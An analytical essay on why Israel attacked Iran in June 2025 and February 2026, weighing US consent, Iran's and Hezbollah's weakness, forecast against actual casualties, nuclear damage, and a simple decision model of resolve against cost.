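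Israel seems to have set a June deadline because of Iran's air defences, which one person told Shih and colleagues the Israelis expected Iran to have rebuilt by the second half of the year. American intelligence had already found Hezbollah trying to rearm, but neither this source nor the account of Netanyahu's February presentation gives the group's possible recovery as a reason for the date. Iran International's *Israeli officials say Trump gave green light for Iran attack* (2025), relaying Axios, reports that Israel's military also believed Iran would within weeks open an underground enrichment plant that even American bombers could not destroy. Barak had issued a similar warning in 2011, so the claim deserves some caution.

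Several smaller reasons also favoured June. The Mossad had hidden drones and missile launchers inside Iran, and Iranian security services might have found them if Israel had waited. Kurilla, who had worked on the war plans with Israel, was about to retire. Clear summer nights suited surveillance and bombing. Israeli leaders thought foreign opinion would be more favourable if they gave diplomacy a chance first, and after 12 June they could claim to have done so.

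An Israeli official told Shih and colleagues that there had been "no better time" to attack, since Iran and its allies had never been weaker. He insisted that this alone would not have been enough and that Israel had acted out of necessity, but someone defending a surprise attack would probably say that whether or not it was true. Drawing on officials and advisers from both countries, Shih and colleagues conclude that Israel seized an unusual opportunity rather than responding to an imminent threat.

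### Other possible motives

That week, some ultra-Orthodox lawmakers were threatening to help dissolve Netanyahu's government in a vote on 11 June, amid a dispute over military service. A source told The Jerusalem Post that the crisis was "the perfect smoke screen" for the attack. The crisis could also have been a reason to attack, because coalition partners find it harder to bring down a government in the first days of a major war.

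The crisis might have affected which day Netanyahu chose, but it is unlikely to have decided whether Israel attacked. He had wanted to attack in April or May, and by March his government had reportedly settled on June as the deadline.

Netanyahu's rivals also wanted Israel to be tougher on Iran. Before the war, opposition leader Yair Lapid accused him of wasting opportunities to strike it, according to The Times of Israel's *PM says those critiquing failure to strike Iran opposed past actions*. Most of Israel's security establishment and political parties supported the attack when it came. Netanyahu therefore had something to gain politically, but another prime minister would have faced much the same incentives.

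Israel was also under pressure over Gaza. European governments were criticising the starvation there, and the European Union had announced that it would reconsider its trade agreement with Israel. Some political scientists said that the attack on Iran drew attention away from Gaza. It may well have, but the main evidence that Netanyahu intended this is the timing, and he had ordered the preparations more than six months earlier.

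There is better evidence that Israel wanted to act before Trump accepted a weak agreement. Israeli officials privately worried he would sign something like the 2015 deal and declare success, according to the NZ Herald, while Trump's advisers feared Netanyahu would wreck the negotiations. Danny Citrinowicz, the former Israeli intelligence official, thought Israel should have waited. He argued that an agreement would at least have left fewer unknowns, since after the bombing nobody was sure where Iran's enriched uranium and centrifuges were. By 13 June, however, Khamenei had rejected the American terms, so a deal that Israel disliked had become less likely.

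### Could Israel have attacked without American consent?

Israel kept to Biden's limits in October 2024 and left Iran's nuclear sites and oil industry alone. This is weak evidence that an American president could still hold Israel back when Iran was exposed, because Israel was not ready to attack the nuclear sites properly when it accepted those limits. It had not yet destroyed Iran's air defences, it was fighting Hezbollah, and it had barely begun to plan a long campaign.

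The oil industry was an easier target, so sparing it was more of a concession, but Biden may not have been the only obstacle to striking it. Lapid said he had proposed striking the oil fields and that Netanyahu "was afraid, and stopped it". Doran, a Hudson Institute writer who defends Netanyahu, quotes Lapid's remark as an example of unfair criticism.

April 2025 better shows what an American refusal could do. Hezbollah had accepted a ceasefire, Assad had fallen and the S-300s were probably out of action. Israel wanted to attack within weeks, but Trump refused, and Israel waited for about two months. Earlier presidents had restrained Netanyahu in a similar way. In Michigan Public's *Israel was once deterred from striking Iran* (2025), Ilan Goldenberg, a former American official, describes showing the Israelis that the United States could strike Iran much more effectively, while telling them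 not to do it themselves.

By June, an American refusal might not have prevented an Israeli attack. American intelligence thought that Netanyahu would attack alone, and Trump's advisers doubted that they could stop him. Their judgements are better evidence than Israeli claims made after a successful war, because they were trying to predict what he would do. But attacking without American aircraft is easier than attacking against an American president's wishes. Netanyahu never had to show that he would defy Trump, who had given way by the time the attack began.

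The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* calls Israel's dependence on direct American participation unprecedented. Israel relied heavily on American and other foreign help against Iranian missiles and had to wait for American bombers to strike Fordow on 22 June. Porat adds that Washington had quickly resupplied Israel with munitions after Trump's return to office.

This dependence gave Trump only limited control over whether Israel attacked. On the eve of the attack, Axios reported that the United States would not join in the bombing but would almost certainly help defend Israel against retaliation, as it had in April 2024. Trump could hardly use Israel's need for protection to prevent an attack if everyone expected him to protect Israel anyway. He had more influence over what the attack could achieve, since he could refuse the bombs and aircraft needed for Fordow. He also had some say over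 the targets. The White House told Israel that he opposed its plan to kill Khamenei, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

Without Trump's consent, Israel could probably still have seriously damaged Natanz and Iran's missile forces. But it would have had little hope of destroying Fordow, and it would have risked a rift with the country that supplied its fighter jets and bombs. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post described Trump's attitude as part of the opportunity to strike, alongside the weakness of Iran and its allies.

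Waiting for the 60 days to pass made a rift with Washington less likely, but it gave Iran more time to repair its air defences. It also left the decision partly to Tehran. If Khamenei had accepted the American terms, Netanyahu would have had to either attack a country that had just reached an agreement with Trump or let it recover.

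## What did the June 2025 war cost Israel, compared with what had been feared?

Iran's missiles killed about 30 people in Israel in June 2025, and Israel lost no crewed aircraft. In 2012 Israeli officials had forecast 200 to 500 deaths if an attack on Iran led to war, and a retired Israeli colonel said in 2025 that the country had braced for about 5,000. The toll was lower mostly because Hezbollah did not join the war. Israel still needed American interceptors to limit the damage and American bombs to reach Fordow.

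### What Israelis had been told to expect

Barak meant his forecast to calm people. In November 2011 media reports suggested that Iranian retaliation could kill 100,000 Israelis. Barak replied on the radio that there would not be 100,000 casualties, or 10,000, or 1,000, the Associated Press (2011) reported. Soon afterwards he said there would not be "even 500 dead, so long as people stay in their homes", according to AFP's *No Iran strike 'for the moment'* (2011). People later repeated 500 as his prediction, but he had said deaths would not reach that number.

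Officials produced several estimates in 2012, all assuming a war on more than one front. Matan Vilnai, the outgoing minister for civil defence, said in August that the government was preparing for 500 deaths in a 30-day war, with hundreds of rockets and missiles hitting populated areas each day (Associated Press, 2012). Experts who briefed the security cabinet put the worst case at fewer than 300 deaths in three weeks. The Jerusalem Post reported that they expected thousands of missiles from Lebanon, Syria and Gaza.

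The Defence Ministry's estimate was lower still. According to Naharnet's *Experts Predict 200 Israeli Fatalities in War with Hizbullah, Iran* (2012), the ministry expected 200 civilian deaths if Hezbollah joined the war and 300 if Syria did too. It assumed that Iran would hold back some of its missiles, that Israeli aircraft would destroy others on the ground, and that shelters and early warning would protect most people.

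The Israeli government had a reason to keep its estimates low while it was considering an attack. Global Issues' *Israel Shields Public from Risks of War with Iran* (2012) accused it of playing down the danger. The article estimated that Iran had about 450 missiles that could reach Israel, and that roughly 100 would hit Israeli cities if a fifth got through.

The figure of 5,000 deaths comes from Miri Eisin, the former intelligence officer who had warned in 2024 about Iran's remaining allies. She gave it on the fourth day of the war, in Iran International's *'We expected 5,000 deaths'* (2025). She assumed that Iran would fire more barrages and that Hezbollah and the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, would attack at the same time. Eisin called the figure a "guesstimate" based on worst cases, made so that hospitals could prepare.

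Aircraft losses were a separate worry. In 2009, Toucan's *Study on a Possible Israeli Strike on Iran's Nuclear Development Facilities* judged an attack possible but "complex and high risk". According to The Forward's *Latest Study Supports View That Iran Attack Unlikely To Work*, the study warned that an advanced Russian air defence system could shoot down 20% to 30% of the attacking aircraft, or 16 to 24 of the roughly 80 it envisaged for a single mission. Reports that Iran had such a system were unconfirmed in 2009, so the warning became more relevant once Russia delivered the S-300 in 2016.

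Globes' *Attack on Iran will cost Israeli economy NIS 167b* (2012) reports a forecast by BDI, an Israeli business information company, that an attack on Iran would cost Israel's economy 167 billion shekels, nearly a fifth of its annual output at the time. BDI put the direct cost at 47 billion shekels, triple that of the 32-day Lebanon war of 2006, because the fighting would now reach the centre of the country. The other 120 billion was output that Israel would lose over five years if a tenth of its small businesses collapsed.

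### What the war cost

The table compares these forecasts with the results. The missile total comes from JINSA's *Cost Estimates During the U.S.-Israel Iran War* (2025), and the interception rates come from Israel's Defence Ministry, as reported by FDD (2025), an American think tank. The range for missile hits comes from *Iranian Missile Impacts in Israel* by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. The number of THAAD interceptors comes from *US used about a quarter of its high-end missile interceptors* by Mezzofiore, Qiblawi and Araújo.

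| | Forecast | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the war | Three weeks to 30 days | 12 days |
| Deaths in Israel | 200–500 (2012), or 5,000 in the worst case Eisin described | 28–33 |
| Injuries in Israel | No figure in these forecasts | More than 3,200 |
| Rockets from Lebanon | 2,500–3,000 a day (Reichman University) | None from Hezbollah |
| Iranian weapons fired | Part of a stock of about 450 missiles (2012) | 574 ballistic missiles, over 1,000 drones |
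| Share intercepted | 80% of missiles (Global Issues' assumption) | 86% of missiles, 99% of drones |
| Missiles that hit | About 100 | 35–65 |
| Crewed aircraft lost | 16–24 in one mission | None in about 1,500 sorties |
| Economic damage | 167 billion shekels over five years | Property damage of perhaps $2–3 billion; wider losses not yet clear |
| Interceptors used | No figure in these forecasts | 100–150 American THAADs and an undisclosed number of Arrows |

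The death toll varies with the date and the method of counting. FDD reports 28 civilian deaths. Iran International's *Israel struck over 1,480 targets in Iran during 12-day war* (2025) adds a woman who reportedly had a cardiac arrest during an air-raid siren, and later Israeli counts reach 33. One missile killed nine people in Bat Yam, south of Tel Aviv, about 30% of the total.

About one in twelve of Iran's 574 missiles hit a place that Israel was trying to protect, by the count in JINSA's *Operation Rising Lion Exposes Strain on U.S.-Israel Air Defenses*. The paper counts 273 interceptions and 49 hits among missiles that threatened towns, bases or infrastructure, an interception rate of 85%. The other 250 or so missiles presumably failed, fell short or headed for empty ground, so the share that hit is lower than the 14% that the 86% interception rate might suggest.

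The table's estimate of property damage is rough. The Defence Ministry said interceptions had prevented more than $15 billion in property damage. If the missiles that got through did as much damage on average as the intercepted ones would have done, they caused about $2.4 billion. BDI's estimate of the direct cost was worth about $12 billion in 2012, but it included military spending as well as property damage. Most of BDI's total is business losses over five years, which nobody can check before 2030.

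Far more people died in Iran. Iran's government counted 1,060 dead, and HRANA, a human rights group based in the United States, counted 1,190. HRANA identified 436 of them as civilians and 435 as military personnel but could not classify the other 319, so civilians made up between 37% and 63% of its total. ACLED's *Twelve days that shook the region* (2025) reports that Israel killed more than 30 senior commanders and at least 11 nuclear scientists.

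### Why fewer Israelis died than expected

The Defence Ministry's experts were about right on how deadly Iran's own missiles would be. In 2012 they expected less than one death per ballistic missile, and the 49 hits counted by JINSA killed an average of about 0.6 people each. At that rate, even the 100 hits feared in Global Issues would have killed about 60 people. Most of the 200 to 500 deaths in the official forecasts must therefore have been expected from other sources, above all Hezbollah, which stayed out of the war.

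Eisin did not say how many deaths each assumption added, so the figure of 5,000 cannot be broken down in the same way. But Netanyahu had feared 5,000 to 10,000 deaths from a war with Hezbollah alone in 2023, which suggests that planners expected most of the 5,000 deaths to come from attacks from Lebanon. Syria mattered less. It accounted for 100 deaths in the Defence Ministry's forecast, and civil war had worn down Assad's army long before he fell.

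The second reason is that Iran could not keep up its early rate of fire. It had launched 370 missiles by 16 June, according to Eisin, or more than 100 a day. By then, 24 people in Israel had died. If JINSA's total is right, Iran fired only about 200 more in the remaining eight days, about 25 a day. If it had kept up the early rate and the same share of missiles had got through, about 90 people would have died by the end of the war.

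Israel was destroying Iran's missile launchers, and claimed to have destroyed a third of them by 16 June and about half by 18 June. By then, Iran's barrages had shrunk to a handful of missiles, the Institute for the Study of War reported. According to the *Final Situation Report* (2025) from IDSF, an Israeli security institute, Israel ultimately destroyed about 65% of the launchers, as well as 800 to 1,000 missiles before Iran could fire them. Iran may also have been saving missiles. JINSA estimates that it used between a third and half of its medium-range stock, so another two weeks at the early rate would have used up the rest.

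Surprise helped too. Iran took 18 hours to fire its first missile, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran's next war could hit Israel faster than ever* (2026). Eisin had expected an immediate response and attributed the delay to Israel's killing of the commanders who would have given the orders.

Israeli aircraft could hunt missile launchers day after day only because Iran's air defences had failed. The loss of those defences protected Israeli civilians as well as aircrews, though it saved fewer lives than Hezbollah's absence did. Losing 16 to 24 aircraft would have put at most about 50 crew members at risk, but the military damage would have been severe because Israel had only 25 F-15Is. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* cites an Israeli navigator who claims that Iran fired no surface-to-air missiles.

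Nobody can know whether Hezbollah would have joined the war if its arsenal had been intact. If it would have stayed out anyway, its defeat reduced the risk Israel took on 13 June but did not save the lives the forecasts imply.

### The costs that remained

The June 2025 war was far worse for Israelis than Iran's two attacks of 2024, which killed nobody in Israel itself. Analysts warned after the October 2024 attack that inaccurate missiles would do more harm in cities than on air bases, and they were right. NIAC describes shock waves that badly damaged dozens of buildings at a time. Iranian missiles also hit a hospital and a research centre.

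Israel could not have kept the damage to this level alone. According to JINSA, American THAAD interceptors made up 47.7% of all the interceptors used, and Israel's own Arrows made up the rest. JINSA estimates that the United States used up 14% of its THAAD interceptor stock, while Mezzofiore and colleagues' sources put the share at about a quarter. Those sources also said that the United States had sent two of its seven THAAD systems to Israel and was firing interceptors much faster than industry could replace them.

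JINSA found that slightly more missiles got through in periods when THAADs made up over 60% of the interceptors fired. Israel may have been short of Arrows at those times, or Iran may have fired barrages that were harder to intercept. Since Israel keeps its interceptor stock secret, outsiders cannot tell how many more weeks it could have fought. The American stock has continued to fall, and CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* put it at about 250 THAADs after further use in the 2026 war.

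Israel also needed the United States to attack Fordow, because its heaviest bunker-buster, at about 5,000 pounds, could not reach the centrifuges there. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026), Israel does not seem to have attacked Fordow before the Americans did.

In the early hours of 22 June, six American B-2 stealth bombers dropped twelve GBU-57s on the Fordow plant. These bombs weigh about 30,000 pounds, and no air force had used them in combat before. A seventh B-2 dropped two more on the underground enrichment halls at Natanz, and a submarine fired over two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. The strikes took 25 minutes. Israel bombed Fordow's access roads and one of its entrances the next day. Iran responded to the American attack by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, and the war ended on 24 June.

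### What the strikes did to the nuclear programme

Israel did extensive damage without American bombs. On the first day it destroyed the above-ground plant at Natanz where Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, and the site's power supply. Inspectors first thought Israel had missed the underground halls, but satellite images later indicated direct hits. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the damage there serious.

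Israel also attacked three centrifuge workshops, which would make it harder for Iran to replace the machines it had lost. Israeli and American strikes at Isfahan damaged or destroyed more than 20 structures, including a uranium conversion plant and a plant for turning enriched uranium into metal, a step towards making the core of a bomb. Israel also hit the unfinished reactor at Arak and several sites near Tehran that it linked to weapons research.

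The result at Fordow is less certain, because the plant is inside a mountain, where commercial satellites cannot photograph it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks the bombs probably destroyed or severely damaged both Fordow and the main plant at Natanz. American officials said much the same, though they had an obvious interest in the operation's success. An admission by Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, is more telling. He had dismissed the strikes of October 2024 as causing "limited damage", but this time he acknowledged that "our facilities have been seriously damaged".

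The largest gap in the strikes' results is the 408.6 kg of uranium that Iran had already enriched to 60%. Grossi said that American missiles appeared to have hit the entrances to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored enriched material, but blocking a tunnel does not destroy the material inside. IDSF wrote in its report on the war that the stockpile's fate was still under investigation. The strikes therefore did more to stop Iran from enriching new uranium than to remove the uranium it could use for a first bomb.

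Forecasts in 2012 put the delay to Iran's nuclear program from an Israeli attack at one to five years. Nobody can know how long Iran would have needed to recover from the June 2025 war, because Israel and the United States attacked again eight months later. Michael Eisenstadt, an American military analyst, had told The Forward in 2009 that a single operation would not be enough: "Once you attack once, you are committed to a long-term policy of prevention". If he was right, keeping Iran from a bomb would bring Israel further losses beyond those of June 2025.

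## Did the attack of February 2026 also wait for an opening?

Yes, but the opening was mainly Washington's willingness to take part. Late in 2025 Netanyahu ordered plans for Israel to attack Iran alone in the spring or early summer of 2026. His generals doubted that this would achieve much until the United States joined. The two countries attacked together on 28 February, one to four months earlier than first planned. The day was chosen because Iran's leaders were about to meet. That autumn Netanyahu pressed for another attack, but Trump withheld his support, and by 3 December Israel had not launched one.

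### What Iran and Hezbollah had rebuilt

Iran ended the June 2025 war with far fewer missiles and launchers than it had at the start. Reuters reports that when Netanyahu visited Washington in February 2026, he briefed Trump on Iran's growing missile programme, pointed out particular sites, and warned that Iran might one day be able to hit the United States. Netanyahu was trying to win Trump's support for an attack, so his briefing is weak evidence of how far Iran had recovered.

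The worries of Israel's commanders are better evidence. *An emboldened Israel is seizing opportunities to remake region*, a New York Times article from the war's first week, reports that they were unsure they could protect Israeli cities from the ballistic missiles Iran would fire in response. One reason may have been Israel's supply of interceptors, which the June war had depleted. Iran's air defences had recovered less, and within days of the first strikes Israeli and American aircraft controlled the skies over Iran.

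Hezbollah had received money from Iran and refused to disarm across Lebanon unless Israel stopped its air strikes and left the strips of Lebanese territory it still held. In January 2026 the Lebanese army said it had taken operational control of Lebanon south of the Litani river, except for the areas Israel held. Orna Mizrahi, a former Israeli deputy national security adviser, told Halbfinger and Bergman that this did not mean Hezbollah's forces there were gone. She said Israeli troops had found launchers or other military equipment in "every two houses or so" during the 2024 campaign and had not had time to clear them all.

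Huge protests broke out in Iran in January, and the Revolutionary Guards killed thousands of people in suppressing them. Iran's military recovery gave Israel a reason to attack soon, and its growing political instability gave Israel reason to hope that an attack might bring the government down.

### From a solo attack to a joint one

According to three Israeli defence officials who spoke to Halbfinger and Bergman, Netanyahu told the military at the end of 2025 to plan for Israel to strike alone between April and June. Commanders were unenthusiastic, and one official said they did not believe Israel could achieve much more by itself than it had in June 2025. They changed their minds when it became clear that the United States would take part and was massing forces in the region. The Americans supplied a huge fleet of tanker aircraft, which let Israel launch more planes on the first day than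 it ever had and attack Iran's missile launchers on a scale it could not have managed alone.

Guy Azriel of the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS gives a slightly different timeline. He writes that Israel decided in November 2025 to kill Khamenei and began secretly planning the attack for May or June. Netanyahu and Trump then agreed to bring it forward when they met in late December at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate.

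Reuters describes Trump as much less decided. Two people told the agency that Netanyahu said at Mar-a-Lago that he was not fully satisfied with the results of the June war. Trump was open to another bombing campaign but wanted to try negotiating again first. Two events in January then moved him towards an attack. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without losing anyone, which suggested that an ambitious operation could succeed with few American casualties. Trump also publicly promised to help the Iranian protesters. Israeli and American officers began planning together in secret meetings soon afterwards.

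The accounts agree that Israel first planned to act alone, which Israel Katz, the defence minister, also said on television in March, and they roughly agree on the original date. They differ on when Trump committed himself. Reuters is more convincing on this because it spoke to people close to both leaders, and its version explains why American and Iranian negotiators were still meeting in Geneva on 17 February. Those talks could have been a deception, as some Israeli officials said of the diplomacy before the June war. However, if Trump had settled on war in December, he would hardly have needed a briefing from Netanyahu in February or a phone call from him two days before the attack.

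*What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) also traces the war to January. Ben-Yishai reports Netanyahu's view that Trump's promise to the protesters set the process in motion, and that Netanyahu "merely seized an opportunity" by quickly offering Trump a plan to fulfil it. Netanyahu had a strong motive to hold this view, because many Americans believed he had dragged their country into the war, a charge he dismissed as "fake news". Trump has said that the decision was his alone.

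It is unclear whether Israel would have attacked without Trump. On 24 February Marco Rubio told a few congressional leaders that Israel was likely to attack whether or not the United States took part, and that Iran would then probably hit American targets. American intelligence did expect such retaliation. But Rubio's warning was also an argument for joining, and by then Israel's generals were counting on American help, so the warning is weak evidence of what they would have recommended if Trump had refused in January.

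### How the leaders chose the day

By late February Trump had approved an operation in principle but had not fixed a date. Bad weather ruled out one possible day. Then both governments learned that Khamenei and his closest lieutenants would meet at his compound in Tehran on Saturday, 28 February. They first expected the meeting in the evening, but new intelligence indicated that it would take place that morning.

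Less than 48 hours before the attack, Netanyahu called Trump. Three people briefed on the call told Reuters that Netanyahu argued there might never be a better chance to kill Khamenei and to avenge Iranian plots to assassinate Trump. He also said that Iranians might overthrow their government. The CIA disagreed, having judged that a hardliner would probably succeed Khamenei. Trump gave the order on 27 February. Azriel reports that Israel's wider security cabinet approved the plans in a telephone meeting that began at 2 a.m., a few hours before the first bombs fell.

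Ben-Yishai writes that Israeli military intelligence came upon this opportunity unexpectedly. That is compatible with Azriel's claim that Israel had decided in November to kill Khamenei, since a government can choose a target long before it knows where he will be. But the chance to kill so many leaders within minutes led both governments to act hastily. According to Ben-Yishai, Trump approved the attack before the United States had prepared for Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas.

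### The war and its price

The first strikes killed Khamenei. Iran fired on Israel, American bases and Gulf states allied with the United States, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. Reuters reported that more than 2,300 Iranian civilians and at least 13 American service members had died by the war's fourth week. The civilian death toll was at least three times that of the entire June 2025 war, by HRANA's figures.

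Hezbollah joined in at about 1 a.m. on 2 March, with a single weak volley of rockets and drones at northern Israel. It described the attack as a response to Israeli provocations, but Mizrahi called it a "stupid adventure". Analysts told Halbfinger and Bergman that Israel had prepared a new campaign in Lebanon months earlier and was waiting for an excuse. Israel bombed Hezbollah's leaders in Beirut and targets across the country the same day, killing 52 people, according to the Lebanese government. Israeli troops took more ground near the border that night.

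Hezbollah could still do more than that first volley suggested. By early June it had been firing missiles for weeks, and its drones were causing casualties almost every day, according to Yaakov Katz's *Striking Iran without US green light strengthened Israeli deterrence* (2026). Ya Libnan's *Iran vows to break stalemate* (2026) reports that on 1 December the United Nations accused both sides of war crimes in Lebanon, and Israel of crimes against humanity. Israel rejected the UN report as biased.

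A ceasefire with Iran in April did not last. On 7 June Israel bombed Beirut in response to Hezbollah's attacks, and Iran fired missiles at Israel. That evening Trump said in several interviews that he did not want Israel to retaliate. Israel struck Iran the next morning anyway, hitting air defences and other targets.

This was the closest Israel came in 2026 to attacking Iran against Trump's stated wishes, but it was a limited reply to a missile attack, far smaller than a campaign against the nuclear programme. Yaakov Katz points out that the United States must have known in advance, because American officers work inside Israeli bases and would have seen the planes. He suspects that the two governments had quietly agreed on it. Netanyahu told ministers that Trump had asked whether the Iranian missiles had killed any Israelis and had pressed him to limit the response (Ettinger 2026, *Netanyahu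 says Trump pressed him to curb Israel’s response to Iranian attacks*). Eyal Zamir, the Israeli chief of staff, said that Israel could strike Iran alone but preferred to preserve the partnership.

On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding meant to end the war. They soon fell out over the Strait of Hormuz, and by late August Trump had lost interest in reviving the agreement on its original terms, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The US Navy blockaded Iranian ports and escorted tankers through the strait, where ships were still hitting mines at the end of November.

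### What the war delayed and what survived

Ben-Yishai, relying on anonymous Israeli experts in intelligence, military operations and nuclear science, reported that the fighting had set Iran's nuclear programme back three to five years, damaged its air defences and missile programme, and devastated its arms industry. But he thought Israel's position had been strongest in June 2025. In his view, the June memorandum gave Iran money to rebuild in exchange for vague promises, and let it use Trump to restrict what Israel could do in Iran and Lebanon.

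Three to five years is within the range that analysts forecast in 2012 for an Israeli attack without American help, but achieving it took two wars and American bombers. The estimate is also uncertain, because neither war removed Iran's enriched uranium, the material for a first bomb. *Israele, Eisenkot annuncia l'accordo per il governo del "cambiamento"* (2026), an article in the Italian newspaper La Notizia citing Axios, reports that in early December Eisenkot, by then trying to form Israel's next government, called this stock of about 440 kg enriched to 60% the main problem. That is slightly more than inspectors reported just before the June 2025 war, but Iran was still enriching then, so the extra uranium may date from before the war.

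The United States and Israel suspect that Iran has an underground nuclear facility at a site called Pickaxe Mountain, though IBTimes UK's *'Find Out Who the Government Is'* notes that nobody outside Iran is sure what happens there. Trump has named the site as a possible target.

### The attacks that did not happen

Netanyahu wanted to attack again in the autumn. The Financial Times reported that Israel had a multi-day operation larger than February's ready for the weekend of 10 October, but cancelled it when Trump objected. The planned targets included nuclear facilities and civilian infrastructure. Trump did not want a new war just before the American midterm elections on 3 November, according to the summary in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump blocked Netanyahu's planned October offensive against Iran*.

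i24NEWS's *Trump considered Iran strike before election, but Israel’s military chief opposed it* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Its sources say that Trump wanted to strike about a month before the election and that Zamir objected. Both reports can be true only if Trump changed his mind within a short time, which would not be out of character, or if they describe different plans.

Other reports concern a smaller operation in the days before Israel's election on 27 October. The Times of Israel's *Zamir said to again warn that Netanyahu advancing ill-advised action against Iran* summarises several of them. The New York Times reported that Zamir had blocked an air strike Netanyahu had sought for weeks, and then worried that a separate action, short of an open strike, might provoke Iran into attacking. Israel's Channel 12 said that Zamir demanded signed legal authorisation. The Indian Express'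 *Netanyahu wanted to strike Iran before Israel election. Then US found out* recounts a later Channel 12 broadcast, which said that an Israeli official had acted rashly and alerted the Americans, who stopped the plan.

These reports conflict in places. On 26 October Channel 12 described Zamir as the only security chief who opposed the action, but in November it said that other senior officials had opposed it too. Channel 12 also said that Roman Gofman, the head of the Mossad, had backed the plan, while sources told The Jerusalem Post that he had not supported going ahead over the objections of Zamir and Trump. The newspaper confirmed a Washington Post report that Netanyahu had wanted the Mossad to act without telling Zamir (The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu asked Gofman about op. against Iran without notifying Eyal Zamir*). Netanyahu's office said an attack before the election was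 never on the agenda. Many of the sources probably come from the defence establishment, where some suspected Netanyahu of using Iran to win votes. The reports are therefore good evidence that Netanyahu and Zamir quarrelled, but weaker evidence of what Zamir prevented.

The evidence for late November is firmer. Netanyahu had lost his majority and was running a caretaker government. *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week*, an Associated Press report in Arab News, says he told the Americans that Israel would strike Iran alone but asked them to help defend it against Iran's response. A regional security official said that Israel was "a step away" from attacking. The Trump administration resisted, and Netanyahu backed off. His office called this report fake news as well, but Trump confirmed its central point when he told Axios that he had given no green light and that "you have to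 find out who the government is" before striking.

*Netanyahu reportedly sought Eisenkot’s backing for Iran strike* (Weiss, 2026) reports that an American official warned, more bluntly, that an unauthorised attack would end Netanyahu's relationship with Trump. Israel could count on American protection in June 2025 even if it attacked alone, but in November 2026 Trump was apparently willing to leave that protection in doubt.

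Netanyahu also had a political motive. Gayil Talshir, a political scientist at the Hebrew University, said in KNAU's *Israel's Netanyahu and Eisenkot end unity government talks without agreement* (2026) that Netanyahu might start a war to stay in power. He reportedly asked Eisenkot at a meeting on 29 November to support a strike that week, which his office denies. According to CNN's sources, cited in ABP Live's *Netanyahu Sought Rival Eisenkot's Support For Iran Strike This Week*, Eisenkot saw no urgent need for a strike and opposed any attack without the Americans.

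The Irish Times' *After Netanyahu* (2026) reported that as of 3 December Eisenkot had a coalition deal with his main partners and was expected to present a government within days, though the parties to the deal were well short of a majority. Trump had called him on 1 December, and Axios reported that Eisenkot promised to cooperate on Iran. Trump said the same day that he no longer needed an agreement with Tehran, while Iranian officials threatened to force an end to the blockade. American commanders had instructions to be ready for major combat, but Trump reportedly planned to delay a decision until the new year.

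### Which opening mattered most

Khamenei's meeting explains why the war began on that Saturday morning. The people briefed on Netanyahu's call thought it also helped bring Trump to his final decision. But American forces had been gathering for weeks, and the allies had already considered an earlier date. If Khamenei had cancelled the meeting, the attack would most likely have come soon anyway, with less chance of killing him.

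Iran's military weakness made the war possible, but it does not explain the timing, because Iran had been weaker in the summer of 2025 and was rebuilding. As before the June war, Iran's recovery gave Israel a reason to act before an attack became harder. The January protests were a new weakness, and they mattered largely because Trump had promised to help the protesters.

American partnership changed the most between the end of 2025 and February 2026. It turned a plan that Israel's generals disliked into one they supported, and it brought the attack forward. Israel held back without it that autumn, even though Netanyahu still wanted to attack and Iran had just been through a second war. The comparison is imperfect, because Zamir also objected and a caretaker government has less authority to start a war. Netanyahu's original order suggests that Israel might have attacked alone by June 2026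 if Trump had refused, probably with less effect and more damage to Israeli cities.

Trump's willingness to fight created a window of vulnerability for Iran, even though it did not weaken Iran itself, because it made an Israeli attack easier and more effective for a limited time. Gofman reportedly saw it in much the same way and wanted to use the chance of a joint offensive before the window closed. The war itself helped to close the window, because fuel prices rose, Trump's party lost the midterms partly over his handling of the war, and he became reluctant to start another round.

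## Did Israel's resolve change, or only the cost of acting?

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 mostly because doing so had become less dangerous. Even a government no more worried about an Iranian bomb than Israel's was in 2012 would probably have attacked once Hezbollah and Iran's air defences were so weak. Israel's resolve probably did rise after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but the best evidence of this is the campaign against Hezbollah in autumn 2024. A simple model shows why the attack on Iran alone cannot establish whether resolve rose.

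### A model of the decision

Suppose a government is deciding whether to strike a rival's nuclear sites. Let q be the chance that the strike succeeds, C the harm the government expects to suffer if it strikes, and V the most harm it would accept in return for certain success. V is the government's resolve. C covers deaths, lost aircraft and damaged alliances, all put on one scale. The government strikes when:

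q × V > C

Dividing both sides by q gives V > C ÷ q, so a strike is worthwhile only if the government's resolve exceeds C ÷ q. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| | q | C | Resolve needed (C ÷ q) | Decision | What the decision reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival well defended | 0.5 | 90 | 180 | No strike | V is below 180 |
| Rival exposed | 0.7 | 35 | 50 | Strike | V is above 50 |

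Any constant V between 50 and 180 fits both decisions. A government with a V of 100 would hold back while its rival was well defended, because 0.5 × 100 is less than 90, and strike when the rival was exposed, because 0.7 × 100 is more than 35. Observers would be wrong to read its restraint as a bluff or its attack as a sign of new determination.

Greater resolve would instead show up as a government accepting risks and losses that it earlier refused to accept for the same goal. Suppose a government refuses to strike when the resolve needed is only 60, and later strikes when the resolve needed is 100. Its V must have risen from below 60 to above 100.

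All three quantities are leaders' beliefs, so C can fall either because bombs have destroyed the rival's missiles or because leaders learn that the missiles were never as dangerous as they had thought.

### Why a closing window favours acting now

A government can also wait. Waiting has some value even when a strike would be worthwhile today, because an agreement or a change of regime might remove the danger without a war.

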